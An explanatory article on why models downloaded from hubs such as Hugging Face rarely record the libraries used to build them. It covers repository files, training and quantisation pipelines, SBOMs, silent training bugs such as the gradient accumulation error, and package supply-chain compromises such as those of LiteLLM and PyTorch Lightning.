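# Model provenance and build-dependency metadata: why downloaded models often fail to record the libraries used to build them

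## What a downloaded model contains and how it is made

Model provenance is information about how a machine-learning model was made, including what it was made from and who made it. Build-dependency metadata is the part that lists the software whose code or version could have affected the model during its production, such as the training framework, the libraries on top of it and the drivers underneath. Most people who use other people's models get them from a model hub, a public site that hosts and distributes models, the best known of which is Hugging Face. Someone who downloads a model there can quickly list its files but usually cannot tell which version of which training library produced them.

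The files a user downloads together make up the model artefact. Most of it is weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that training has set and that a program multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Weights are harder to interpret than source code. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, distinguish artefacts whose behaviour a person can work out by reading them, such as training scripts, from trained ones, whose behaviour inspection alone does not reveal. The version of the library that computed the weights is at least as hard to determine by inspecting them. If nobody recorded it during training, a downloader has little evidence of which version was used.

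### The files in a model repository

Each model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder with a version history. Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, in *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies*, describe its web page as three tabs: a card that serves as the front page, a list of files with their history of changes, and a community tab for discussions. llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, and a typical file list appears in the instructions for its *quantize* tool. The example is Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. "Open-weight" means that the public can download the model's weights. Its folder has fourteen entries.

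Four of the fourteen files hold the weights, which the publisher has split up so that loading takes less memory. They are in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face recommends as safer and faster than older files in Python's pickle format. A fifth, much smaller file is an index showing which of the four contains each block of weights. Hugging Face's documentation prints part of such an index, which gives the total size of the weights as 16,060,522,496 bytes, or two bytes (16 bits) for each of roughly 8 billion parameters.

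The configuration file, config.json, describes the shape of the network, including the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary size. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for training and running models, reads this file first, builds an empty network of that shape and then loads the weights into it. Without the file, loading normally fails. Another file, generation_config.json, contains default settings for producing text, such as how much randomness to allow.

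Three more files belong to the tokeniser, which cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, since a network can only take numbers as input. One holds the vocabulary, and the other two cover special markers (such as the start of a text) and the longest input the model accepts. The tokeniser has to match the weights exactly, or the numbers will stand for the wrong pieces of text, so hubs usually version and distribute the two together.

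The model card, a file called README.md, is the documentation page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page, it has free text for people and a header in YAML, a machine-readable notation, where the uploader can enter a licence, the training datasets, the base model and so on. The page also advises uploaders to describe the training parameters, but Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says that a card is not required. The remaining entries are a licence, a use policy and a second copy of the weights in Meta's own layout.

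None of the fourteen is meant to list the software that trained the model. The card is the natural place for such a list, but the header recommended in Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* has a field for a library's name, so that the site can show the right loading code, and none for its version. The config.json file commonly includes one version number. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration of a chatbot called rockchatbot, which includes the entry "transformers_version": "4.2.2". That entry covers a single library, and the file has none for the training framework, the GPU software or the data tools.

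### From training data to a file on a hub

Most models on a hub have been through several steps, often at the hands of different people, and each step brings its own software.

Pretraining comes first. A program starts the weights from scratch, runs a huge collection of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This costs so much that few organisations do it, and nearly everyone else starts from weights that one of them has released. Data tools such as Apache Spark clean and filter the text beforehand. The training runs in a framework, typically PyTorch or JAX. NVIDIA's CUDA software executes the framework's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), and in large runs NVIDIA's NCCL library keeps many GPUs in step. All of this software runs on top of the GPU driver and the operating system. Cesarano and Monperrus count the framework version, the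 communication library and the driver each as a dependency of the finished weights.

Teams usually pack this software into a container image, a bundle that runs in much the same way on any suitable machine. The image contains all the software, but its recipe can start from another image, which may itself be built on a third, and can install packages from several sources. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the dependencies are therefore spread across all the layers, and no single file lists them all. Teams also usually don't distribute the image with the weights.

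Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for a particular task or style of behaviour. This can change all the weights. A method that uses less compute is to freeze them and train an adapter, a small file of extra weights added to the base model. LoRA is the most common way to do this. An adapter works only with the exact base it was trained on, and loading it onto another version gives undefined results. Fine-tuning adds at least two Hugging Face libraries to the software list: PEFT, which creates and trains adapters, and TRL, which trains models on example answers or on people's preferences between answers. In distillation, a related step, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, so it depends on two parent models.

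"Merging" can mean either of two operations, neither of which involves new training. The first uses a tool such as mergekit to combine several finished models, for instance by averaging their weights, and the result inherits from all of them. The second folds an adapter into its base model so that users don't have to load the two separately. A short script in Sunbird AI's documentation does this by calling PEFT's merge_and_unload function, saving the merged weights as safetensors and copying the tokeniser from the base model. After this kind of merge, the result has no separate adapter file, and to a downloader it looks like any other full set of weights.

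The last two steps, conversion and quantisation, are usually done together. Conversion rewrites the weights in another file format, most often GGUF for home use, which is the format llama.cpp reads. Quantisation then stores the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model smaller. By llama.cpp's figures, an 8-billion-parameter Llama shrinks from 32.1 GB to 4.9 GB under a popular setting called Q4_K_M. The larger figure assumes 32 bits per weight, but Meta's model usually circulates at 16 bits, which makes the starting size about half as large. People call the result a 4-bit model, though it averages 4.89 bits per weight because the method keeps some blocks at higher precision. Quantisation loses some accuracy. How much depends partly on the user's choices, such as whether to supply an importance matrix, a file the tool uses to decide which weights to preserve most accurately.

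It also depends on the version of the tool, which common instructions leave unspecified. A GGUF guide from the model developer Mistral AI tells users to download and compile the current version of llama.cpp. GGUF-my-repo, the hosted conversion service on Hugging Face, updates to the newest llama.cpp code every six hours. Two people who follow the same instructions a week apart may run different code without knowing it.

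Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that covers the whole life of an AI system, from data collection to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including transitive dependencies, which are libraries that other libraries pull in and that nobody chose directly, the total is 11,508 packages. This total depends on which projects they selected, and much of the set has to do with running models, so it is a poor guide to the build of any one model. Still, a complete list for a single training run would be far too long for anyone to want to type into a model card by hand.

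### The comparison with an ordinary software package

Software developers solved a version of this problem long ago. A JavaScript package installed with npm, or a Java library installed with Maven, comes with a manifest (package.json or pom.xml) that lists the packages it depends on and the acceptable versions of each. The installer reads the manifest and fetches those packages. Developers quickly notice a missing entry because the program fails on the first machine that lacks the package. Many projects also include a lockfile, which pins the exact version of everything the installer fetched, including transitive dependencies.

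So the manifest is accurate largely because the installer needs it. Models have no comparable check. To use finished weights, a person needs a program that can read them and do the arithmetic, and that program doesn't need TRL, NCCL or the scripts that cleaned the training data. If an uploader leaves all of these out, neither the uploader nor anyone who downloads the model gets an error message.

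Ajibode and colleagues trace the gap to the absence of automated package managers on model hubs, which leaves hubs with whatever metadata uploaders fill in by hand, though Hugging Face notes that many libraries also add some metadata to the model card on upload. Ajibode and colleagues also liken config.json to package.json. The comparison works for loading a model, since both files are mandatory and errors in either break things. It doesn't work for recording how a model was built, because package.json lists other software and config.json mostly lists the dimensions of a network.

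A software package's manifest mainly lists what the package needs to run, and it may omit the compiler, for example. But an open-source package comes with its source code, and if its maintainers have arranged for reproducible builds, an outsider can rebuild it and check that the result is identical bit for bit. Retraining a model doesn't allow the same check, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

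Two kinds of document are meant to put such lists into a standard form. One is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software, in which each component can have its own inventory. The current reference text, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients.

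An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), also called an SBOM for AI, extends the inventory to models, datasets and their documentation. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a body of national cybersecurity agencies, treats the AI-specific entries as additions to the ordinary SBOM, because AI systems are software too.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) distinguishes an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from a model card by purpose. A card mainly documents how a model behaves and what it is for, while an AIBOM arranges supply-chain information for machines to process. In practice, AIBOMs often draw on model cards. A tool that generates an AIBOM from a hub repository uses what the uploader put there, so a training library that appears nowhere in the repository will not appear in the AIBOM either.

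### The support-desk model

The following example is invented, but each step is routine. A company wants a model to answer customer support questions. Its engineers download an open-weight base model with 8 billion parameters and train an adapter on the company's past support conversations, using PyTorch, Transformers, PEFT and TRL inside a container. They merge the adapter into the base model and upload the result to a public hub. Later, someone who has had no contact with the company downloads the merged model, converts it to GGUF, quantises it to 4 bits so that it fits on a laptop, and uploads the new file under another account.

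The developer of the base model, the company and the stranger have now all shaped the weights. Each used different software, and the stranger knows only what the company chose to publish.

Real uploads of this kind contain few files. The Hugging Face user lovellmnot published *merged-meta-llama-lora-bf16-Q4_K_M-GGUF*, which its name suggests is a Llama model with a merged LoRA adapter, quantised to 4 bits. The repository has three files: a settings file for the version-control system, a 1.89 kB README and a 4.92 GB GGUF file. It has none of the separate configuration and tokeniser files from the original fourteen, because a GGUF file contains that information.

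The cards on such uploads tend to refer readers elsewhere for details. In *LLaMa-Mesh-QLoRa-64-F16-GGUF*, the user MLDen names the hosted service that converted the adapter and points to the original repository. Another uploader's script, *convert to gguf*, writes the card automatically. The card's header lists the base model and a few tags, including "trl" and "sft" (supervised fine-tuning), so a downloader would learn that TRL was involved but not which release.

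Suppose someone installs the stranger's 4-bit file and the model gives odd answers about refunds. The fault might lie in the base model, the company's training run or the conversion. Which versions of PyTorch, Transformers, PEFT, TRL and llama.cpp were used to make the file, and where could the user look that up?

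## Libraries needed to build a model and libraries needed to run it

The person with the laptop needs only one of the five programs in that question, llama.cpp. PyTorch, Transformers, PEFT and TRL were used before the 4-bit file existed, and the laptop can run the model without them. Any of them could still have caused the odd answers about refunds.

A piece of software in a model's history is a build dependency if changing it could have changed the weights. It is a run dependency if it must be present for someone to load or use the model. Software can be a build dependency, a run dependency, both or neither. The table shows these four combinations for the company's merged model, before the stranger converted it, and assumes that the company serves the model with vLLM, a program for running models on servers.

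| | Users must have it | Users can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Could have changed the weights | PyTorch, which did the arithmetic in training and does it again under vLLM | TRL, which ran the fine-tuning |
| Could not have changed the weights | vLLM, which the company installed after training ended | A plotting library that drew charts of the training run |

Read literally, the build test would count every component as a build dependency. No two training runs give the same weights, so the weights could have been different whatever software the company had used. The test is useful only if it is limited to differences that the component itself would cause.

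An outsider can test whether a library's version affects conversion or quantisation, for example by quantising the same merged weights with two releases of llama.cpp and comparing the results. Cesarano and Monperrus count both among the steps that an outsider can repeat and check by hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does. Testing a training library takes several runs on each version, to separate the library's effect from the ordinary variation between runs, and few teams would pay for that. So people mostly judge whether a library affects the model by reasoning about what it does, and they can get it wrong.

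### Code in a program, effects in the weights

*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a software dependency as a relationship in which one component relies on another to function correctly, for example by calling its functions. Bill-of-materials standards have their own definitions. A model's finished weights don't call any functions, but the program that loads them does. The new kind of dependency in the paper's title is an application's reliance on a model, such as the company's support site relying on its model, rather than a model's reliance on a library. The model depends on TRL only in the sense that TRL was used to build it.

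Compiled programs are easier to reason about because they often contain code from their libraries. For example, according to Go's *Package buildinfo*, a program written in Google's Go language includes the version of the toolchain that built it and a list of the modules that went into it. The format in Go (2018) also covers modules that other modules pulled in, with a checksum for each. If one of those modules has a security flaw, the program may well have it too.

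A weights file contains no PyTorch code, so a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through PyTorch stays on the training machine. But if a flaw makes PyTorch calculate some of the weight updates wrongly during training, a very large number of weights in the file will be slightly different, in a way nobody could recognise as a bug.

The compiler is a closer match for a training framework, because what it leaves in the program mostly results from its own choices. Its output is likely to differ between versions as developers add better optimisations, according to *What's in a build environment?*, a guide from Reproducible Builds, a project that helps developers make builds repeatable. Compiler developers deal with this by labelling the output. The widely used compiler GCC, for example, writes its version into the files it produces. One developer found two GCC versions, 7.0.1 and 5.4.0, in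 a single library and asked a mailing list why. Clifton (2017), in *[Question] why contains two gcc version in .comment of a ELF executable*, replied that each version had compiled some of the parts, and linking them had joined the two labels.

The support-desk model similarly combines a base built with one team's software and an adapter built with another's. Merging adds their weights together, but they have no software labels to combine. The closest thing to such a label in most repositories is the single Transformers version in config.json.

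VirtusLab's *Generating SBOMs from Bazel Builds*, part of the consultancy's handbook on the build tool Bazel, distinguishes between the tools that influenced a build, the components a product needs when it runs, and the content that ships inside it. A plain weights file ships with no libraries inside it. According to the *Frequently asked questions* for SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains, a software bill of materials (SBOM) typically describes the components present in the finished artefact. By that standard, an SBOM for a plain weights file can omit PyTorch and TRL and still be correct.

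### Hard cases

The tokeniser library can be both a build dependency and a run dependency. During training it converted the company's conversations into numbers for the network, and a version that split words differently would have led to different weights. Each new customer question then has to be converted with the same vocabulary, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe as a shared dependency of training and inference. On the stranger's laptop, however, llama.cpp does the splitting itself, using the vocabulary stored in the GGUF file, so the original library is only a build dependency. A model's build dependencies stay the same once the weights exist, but its run dependencies change with the file format and the program that loads it.

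Some saved files fail to load unless the user installs a particular third-party package. PyTorch can save an entire model using pickle. Inkawhich (2018) explains in *Saving and Loading Models* that pickle stores only a path to the code that defines the network, so the user's machine must have that code, and also recommends saving only the weights.

In an audit published on HackerNoon, one developer scanned 2,500 models from Hugging Face's "Trending" and "New" lists. Roughly 50 (2%) needed a specific outside package, most often Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO image models. This is one person's sample, so it is a poor guide to the whole hub. Ultralytics is a run dependency of the files that need it because of how they were saved. It is very likely a build dependency too, since the same code would have defined the network in training. Converting the files might let users run the models without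 installing Ultralytics, but the library would still have affected the weights during training.

A model built with scikit-learn, a Python library for classical machine learning, can need almost the same libraries to run as it did to build. According to scikit-learn's *Model persistence*, anyone loading a pickled model should have the same packages, in the same versions, as the training machine, and scikit-learn doesn't support loading a model saved with a different version. After conversion to ONNX, a format for exchanging models between programs, the same model may not even need Python. The pickled version is more annoying to use, but it gives users a reason to find out the training versions. Formats such as safetensors and GGUF removed that annoyance and probably some of the pressure to record the versions.

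A data-filtering tool is a build dependency because it determined what the model saw, even though it never touches the weights and may have run months before training. Suppose the company's script deleted every conversation that contained a card number. Refund requests often contain one, so the script could have removed most of the examples that would have taught the model about refunds. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that even changing a retry policy or a routing rule in the software that collects data can alter a dataset without any change to the sources or the training code, which makes it hard to see where a list of build dependencies should end.

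GPU drivers and numerical kernels, the low-level routines that do arithmetic on a particular chip, are needed to build a model and often to run it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a driver update that changes one of these routines can alter both training and the finished model's outputs. The build used one specific driver, but a user can run the model with any driver that works with their hardware. Someone running llama.cpp on a laptop's CPU doesn't need a GPU driver.

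A logging library normally fails both tests, since it only records numbers that other software computed. Installing it could affect the weights indirectly by forcing another package, such as the numerical library NumPy, to an older version, but recording NumPy's version would cover that. Malicious code is harder to handle, because a package that runs inside the training process can change anything in it. Cesarano and Monperrus recount how, early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling models, which stole cloud credentials and SSH keys. A similar package in a training container could tamper with weights, so for someone worried about attackers, nearly everything in the container passes the build test.

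Whether a quantisation tool is a build dependency depends on which weights are in question. llama.cpp is a build dependency of the stranger's 4-bit file but was not used to build the company's merged model. It also runs the 4-bit file on the laptop, so it is a run dependency there too, possibly in a different version. Some other programs quantise weights while loading them, which makes the quantisation code a run dependency and leaves the file on the hub unchanged. Cesarano and Monperrus add that derived versions often go by the original model's name, so a bug report about "the support-desk model" might concern either file.

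In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which users of the student never need. The teacher passes the build test because it strongly influences the student, but since it is a model, it belongs in the lineage, the record of which earlier models a model came from. The software that ran the teacher still belongs in the build record, because the teacher's output became training data. If the teacher is accessed through a company's API, its name may not identify it, because the company can change the model without changing the name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months.

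### How long a full list would be

In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus published the only large count so far, which covers 48 projects and 11,508 packages. To choose the projects, they listed the jobs that an AI system needs software for, such as coordinating training or storing documents for search, and had a language model propose candidates for each. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, confirmed that someone used it in production. They then traced the dependencies of one released version of each project through six package systems, including Python's PyPI and JavaScript's npm.

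Shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the 48 projects and for most of the transitive packages. Since the stack covers both training and serving, the company in the example would have used only a small part of it.

The count also leaves out software that matters to a model's weights. It excludes GPU drivers, and for components written in C and C++, which are common languages for numerical software, it includes only direct dependencies. A list for one model would have far fewer than 11,508 entries but would need some that this count omits.

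*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a per-model figure. It examined the GitHub code of 52 open language models, which imported an average of about 39 packages each, including modules that come with Python. Thirty of the 52 had a dependency file, with an average of 11.9 entries. These numbers leave out transitive dependencies, and many of the projects are old, with an average creation year of 2021. The study didn't systematically include models from Hugging Face, because most of them have no accessible source code.

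The 52 projects included 482 different packages. More than three quarters of the projects included PyTorch, but 60.1% of the packages appeared only once. A standard form with boxes for the common libraries would therefore miss much of what is particular to each model, though many of the packages that appeared once may not affect the weights.

### How deep a record should go

When the Linux distribution Debian's tools build a package, they can write a file listing every installed package that might affect the result, with exact versions. According to dpkg's *deb-buildinfo(5)*, the file format's manual page, the list includes all recursive dependencies, and the file can also include environment variables known to affect the build. The kernel version appears only if the builder requests it, because it might be sensitive.

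The Reproducible Builds project asks for less. Its *Definitions* lets software developers decide which attributes of the build environment are relevant, though a smaller set is preferable. The project's minimum is a list of the tools and their versions. This works for ordinary software because a rebuild is likely to expose an important omission. Retraining a model wouldn't expose one, which seems a good reason to keep more detailed records for models than for ordinary packages, at least for the training step.

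scikit-learn's advice offers a partial substitute for the missing check. It tells users to save, along with the training data, the code and the library versions, the score that the model achieved in cross-validation, a way of testing a model on data held back from training. Someone who retrains the model later can then see whether the new score falls in the same range.

A record also needs a limit on how far back it goes. SLSA assesses each build separately and sets no requirements for the builds of its dependencies, because otherwise everyone would have to start at the beginning of the supply chain and work forwards. Under this rule, the company with the support-desk model would be responsible for recording its own fine-tuning and the exact version of the base model it started from, and the base model's developer would be responsible for the rest.

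Hashes can shorten the list further. If the company keeps the final training file and records its hash, nobody needs the version of the filtering script to know what data the model was trained on. They would still need the script to find out why the refund conversations were missing.

A careful uploader can provide two documents for different readers. One is a full lockfile of the training environment, for people who want to rebuild that environment or check it for a compromised release. The lockfile may run to hundreds of lines, but a package manager can generate it with one command. It won't include the GPU driver, which belongs to the host machine, or the company's own scripts.

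A short list for readers of the model card should name the components that did the arithmetic, prepared the data or implemented the training method. The company would list the exact base model, PyTorch, CUDA, the GPU driver, Transformers, the tokeniser library, PEFT, TRL and the filtering script. The stranger would list only the merged model's exact version, the llama.cpp release, the Q4_K_M setting and the importance matrix, if there was one.

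## Whether the build libraries matter once the model is finished

Somebody has to write both lists and keep them with the model, and the stranger's laptop will run the 4-bit file without either. The argument for taking the trouble has four steps:

1. Training software can change a model's weights.
2. Ordinary testing can miss the change.
3. When a release turns out to be faulty or compromised, people who hold models need to know whether it went into theirs.
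4. A build record can tell them at a reasonable cost.

Experiments support steps 1 and 2 reasonably well. The support for step 3 is weaker than the recent hacks of Python packages might suggest, because so far the attackers have stolen credentials and computing time, and nobody has reported that they altered a model.

### What library versions do to a trained model

In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility* (2023), Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen trained three small example models on 13 different processors with four container images. They ran every combination five times, for 780 runs, and made training deterministic so that any differences would come from the hardware or the software. The images contained two releases of TensorFlow, Google's training framework, each packaged once by the TensorFlow team and once by NVIDIA. The model that reads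 handwritten digits always scored above 99%. The accuracy of each of the other two, which classify film reviews and credit-card transactions, varied by more than 6%. Because both hardware and software differed between runs, library versions explain only some unknown part of that variation.

Coakley and colleagues traced one effect to a faulty version of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. The TensorFlow team's images included this version, and under them the review model's range on GPUs passed 8%. The fault made identical runs give different results, and rebuilding one image with newer NVIDIA libraries removed it. NVIDIA had fixed the fault in June 2021, but an image the TensorFlow team released in July 2022 still had it. NVIDIA's own image combined the same TensorFlow release with a later cuDNN, so a record listing only "TensorFlow 2.9.1" would not distinguish the two images.

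Older comparisons of whole frameworks disagree. *CrossedWires* (2021) found accuracy gaps of up to 68.1% between PyTorch and TensorFlow models with the same architecture and training settings. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) trained seven networks in four frameworks and found similar accuracy in all of them. The 68.1% gap is a worst case, and the 2019 comparison kept only the best of five runs for each network, which would hide bad runs.

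Training is noisy even when the libraries stay the same, which is one reason to doubt that they matter much. In 2020 experiments by Pham and colleagues, cited in *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026), identical runs differed by up to 2.9% in overall accuracy. *Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026), a paper on decoding brain signals, re-ran its code with a newer PyTorch, a newer CUDA and a different GPU. Single runs on small datasets varied in accuracy, but the average over three runs stayed stable. Even a complete list of library versions doesn't guarantee the same result. *mlr3torch* (2026) reports that the same container image can train different networks on different processors, because the underlying library picks different arithmetic routines for each chip.

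If a library release has no serious bugs, knowing its exact version probably tells you little about how good a model is. But many bugs do the same damage in every run, so averaging won't remove it. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* describes errors in how PyTorch multiplies very large matrices on Apple's graphics chips. The multiplications gave wrong answers with no warning. The errors reproduced across 11 PyTorch releases and depended on the size and memory layout of the matrices and on the library version.

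### The gradient accumulation error

Programmers call a fault like that a silent bug. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) defines silent bugs as those that make a program behave incorrectly without crashing or raising an error. A well-documented silent bug in training libraries became widely known in October 2024.

Training adjusts a model's weights after each batch of examples. If a large batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, a library can process it in parts, add up the corrections from each part (the gradients) and adjust the weights once at the end. This method, gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once, but developers at Unsloth, which makes a fine-tuning library, showed that it often didn't. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin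 Marie with finding it again three years later.

The mistake was in how the libraries averaged the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each token (piece of text). The correct loss for a batch is the total over all its tokens divided by the number of tokens. The libraries instead split the batch into parts, averaged the loss within each part, and then averaged those results. Suppose one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct figure is (30 + 90) / 100 = 1.2, but the average of the two averages is 2. Each token in the short part therefore counts nine times as much as a token in the long one when training adjusts the model's weights.

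Unsloth trained a LoRA adapter on full batches and again with gradient accumulation, then measured the distance between the two sets of weights. The distance grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the developers split the batch into more parts. They put rounding error, which no fix removes, at 0.0068. These figures show that the accumulation bug changed the weights, but not whether it made the models' answers noticeably worse.

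Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) says the problem had been in Transformers "for some time". It affected people who trained language models with the library's standard training program, used its built-in loss and turned on gradient accumulation. Other software had the problem too. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, muellerzr (2024) describes Unsloth's report as showing critical issues in most training frameworks. Unsloth adds that training across several GPUs uses the same method, so large runs were also at risk. Models trained without accumulation were unaffected, as were those whose batches were split into parts with the same number of tokens, because the two averages are then equal.

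If the support-desk company fine-tuned with an old release, the bug probably affected its model, because its conversations vary in length and an 8-billion-parameter model leaves little GPU memory for large batches. To check, a downloader would need both the Transformers version and the accumulation setting. The config.json file might include the version but not the setting. Even the version could be misleading for builds from that month, because Hugging Face told users to install the development code if they wanted the fix before the next numbered release.

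Similar errors keep appearing. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 silent bugs from the public issue pages of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries for large training runs, and listed degraded accuracy among the consequences. It also found three new bugs in the latest stable releases, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. In 2026 the developers of DeepSpeed, another library for large runs, corrected a different accumulation error. According to *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*, the library scaled only part of the gradient when a training program combined two kinds of calculation.

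### What ordinary tests can miss

Most people judge a model by its overall score, which can hide large differences on particular kinds of input. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, the overall scores of identical runs differed by at most 2.9%, but their scores on individual classes, the categories the model had to recognise, differed by up to 52.4%. Zhuang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021, with much larger effects on subgroups of the data than on the overall score. A support model could score about as well as expected on a thousand mixed questions and still answer refund questions badly.

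Checking a model before training doesn't rule out silent errors. *torchtest2* (2026), which checks PyTorch models for mistakes before training, could reach only 3 of 18 silent training errors in a public collection. The other 15 included data lost in transfers between GPUs, compiler bugs and faults in DeepSpeed. A universal test is unlikely, according to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, because the correct output depends on the function, the input and the context. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that compilers, which rewrite a model's calculations to run faster, have received less attention than the libraries themselves.

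Software that runs a finished model can fail just as silently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an add-on network that speeds up a language model by guessing its next words. The measured acceptance of its guesses was about 0.283 in one run and 0.0005 in another. The second run used the same base model and add-on but a later version of the serving program SGLang, and no error appeared. The experimenters had lost some of the earlier run's launch settings, so the version may not be the only difference. The person with the odd refund answers therefore has reason to suspect the laptop's software as well as the training libraries.

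Malicious code that runs during training can also give a model hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal.

If a model passes careful tests on a user's own questions, that user often doesn't need to care about a bug in the libraries used to build it. But tests cover only the questions somebody thought to ask, and knowing about a bug suggests which ones to add. After the accumulation error, for example, it makes sense to compare how a suspect model handles short and long answers.

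### Compromised packages

Attackers have repeatedly put malicious code into packages that model builders install.

The first widely noticed case involved PyTorch's nightly version, a test build published daily. It needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and Python's installer, pip, installed that one instead. This affected people who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022. PyTorch found that the malicious package collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and sent them to an outside server. The malicious code ran only if a program imported the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default, and the stable releases were unaffected.

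In December 2024 attackers published four bad versions of Ultralytics, the library behind the YOLO image models. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first was available for about 12 hours, the second for one hour and the third for about eight. Three of the four installed a cryptocurrency miner, and the other sent out environment variables, which often contain passwords. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) concluded that scanners had wrongly flagged some Ultralytics models on Hugging Face as malicious. They saw no sign that the attackers had used a malicious model file.

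LiteLLM, the model-calling library whose backdoored release stole cloud credentials, suffered two attacks in 2026. In the first, on 24 March, attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Accounts differ on how long these were available. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *25th March 2026*, passed on an earlier count by Daniel Hnyk of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

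The second attack came on 21 October. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and in container images for about two and a half hours. The malicious code ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if no program loaded LiteLLM. Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code stole credentials and could load further code from a remote server.

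The attack closest to model training hit PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises PyTorch training runs. On 30 April 2026 attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its main package, *lightning*. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, says that importing the package started a hidden background process that downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to search for GitHub, npm and cloud credentials. PyPI quarantined both versions within hours. The developers' advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), also describes credential harvesting and mentions no effect on models.

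Attackers have since continued to steal credentials through AI packages. On 17 November they put similar credential-stealing code into Microsoft's Agent Framework, which is used to build AI agents, not to train models. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code copied Hugging Face credential files, among others.

### Theft and alteration

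Nobody has reported that any of these attacks changed a released model's weights. If an attacker copies the passwords from the company's training machine, the support-desk model file stays the same. The company has to replace its credentials and rebuild its machines, but people who downloaded the model have nothing to fix. These cases are better evidence for keeping an inventory of build machines than for publishing a list of libraries with each model.

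The absence of reports is only mildly reassuring, because victims might not notice altered weights. LiteLLM's October release could also fetch more code, so the published package may not contain all the code that ran.

A thief could also later use a stolen Hugging Face token that allows uploads to replace the company's published model with a different file. The build record would still describe the original and wouldn't reveal the swap. A hash of the genuine file would, provided the company had published it somewhere the thief couldn't edit.

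Builders often can't tell from memory whether they were exposed, because many never chose to install LiteLLM. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88% of them did not pin versions in a way that would have avoided the bad release. METU's university notice, *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, includes LiteLLM's statement that customers who ran its official container image were safe in March because the image pinned its dependencies.

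People who find that a bad library release was used to build their model can't patch the finished weights. They can test the model more thoroughly, ask its publisher for a new version, retrain it themselves or stop using it. All of these cost money, so it helps to know which models need attention.

### Finding five models among 400

Suppose an organisation holds 400 models, some its own and some from a hub. The developers of a training library announce that one release, available for a few weeks, corrupted weights. Of the 400 models, 40 were built during those weeks, 20 of those used the library, and the installer picked the bad version for 5 of them. Assume that properly checking a model takes one person two days.

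| What the records contain | Models to check | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 800 |
| Build dates | 40 | 80 |
| Build dates and library names | 20 | 40 |
| Build dates, library names and exact versions | 5 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, and the last step depends heavily on how people install software. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version. At that rate, the final list would have 8 to 10 models instead of 5.

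Build dates are the least reliable entry. A container image made while a bad release was available keeps that release, and a team may go on training with the image for months. People may also disagree about how long the release was available, as they did for LiteLLM in March. Exact versions avoid both problems, so an organisation that has them doesn't need the dates.

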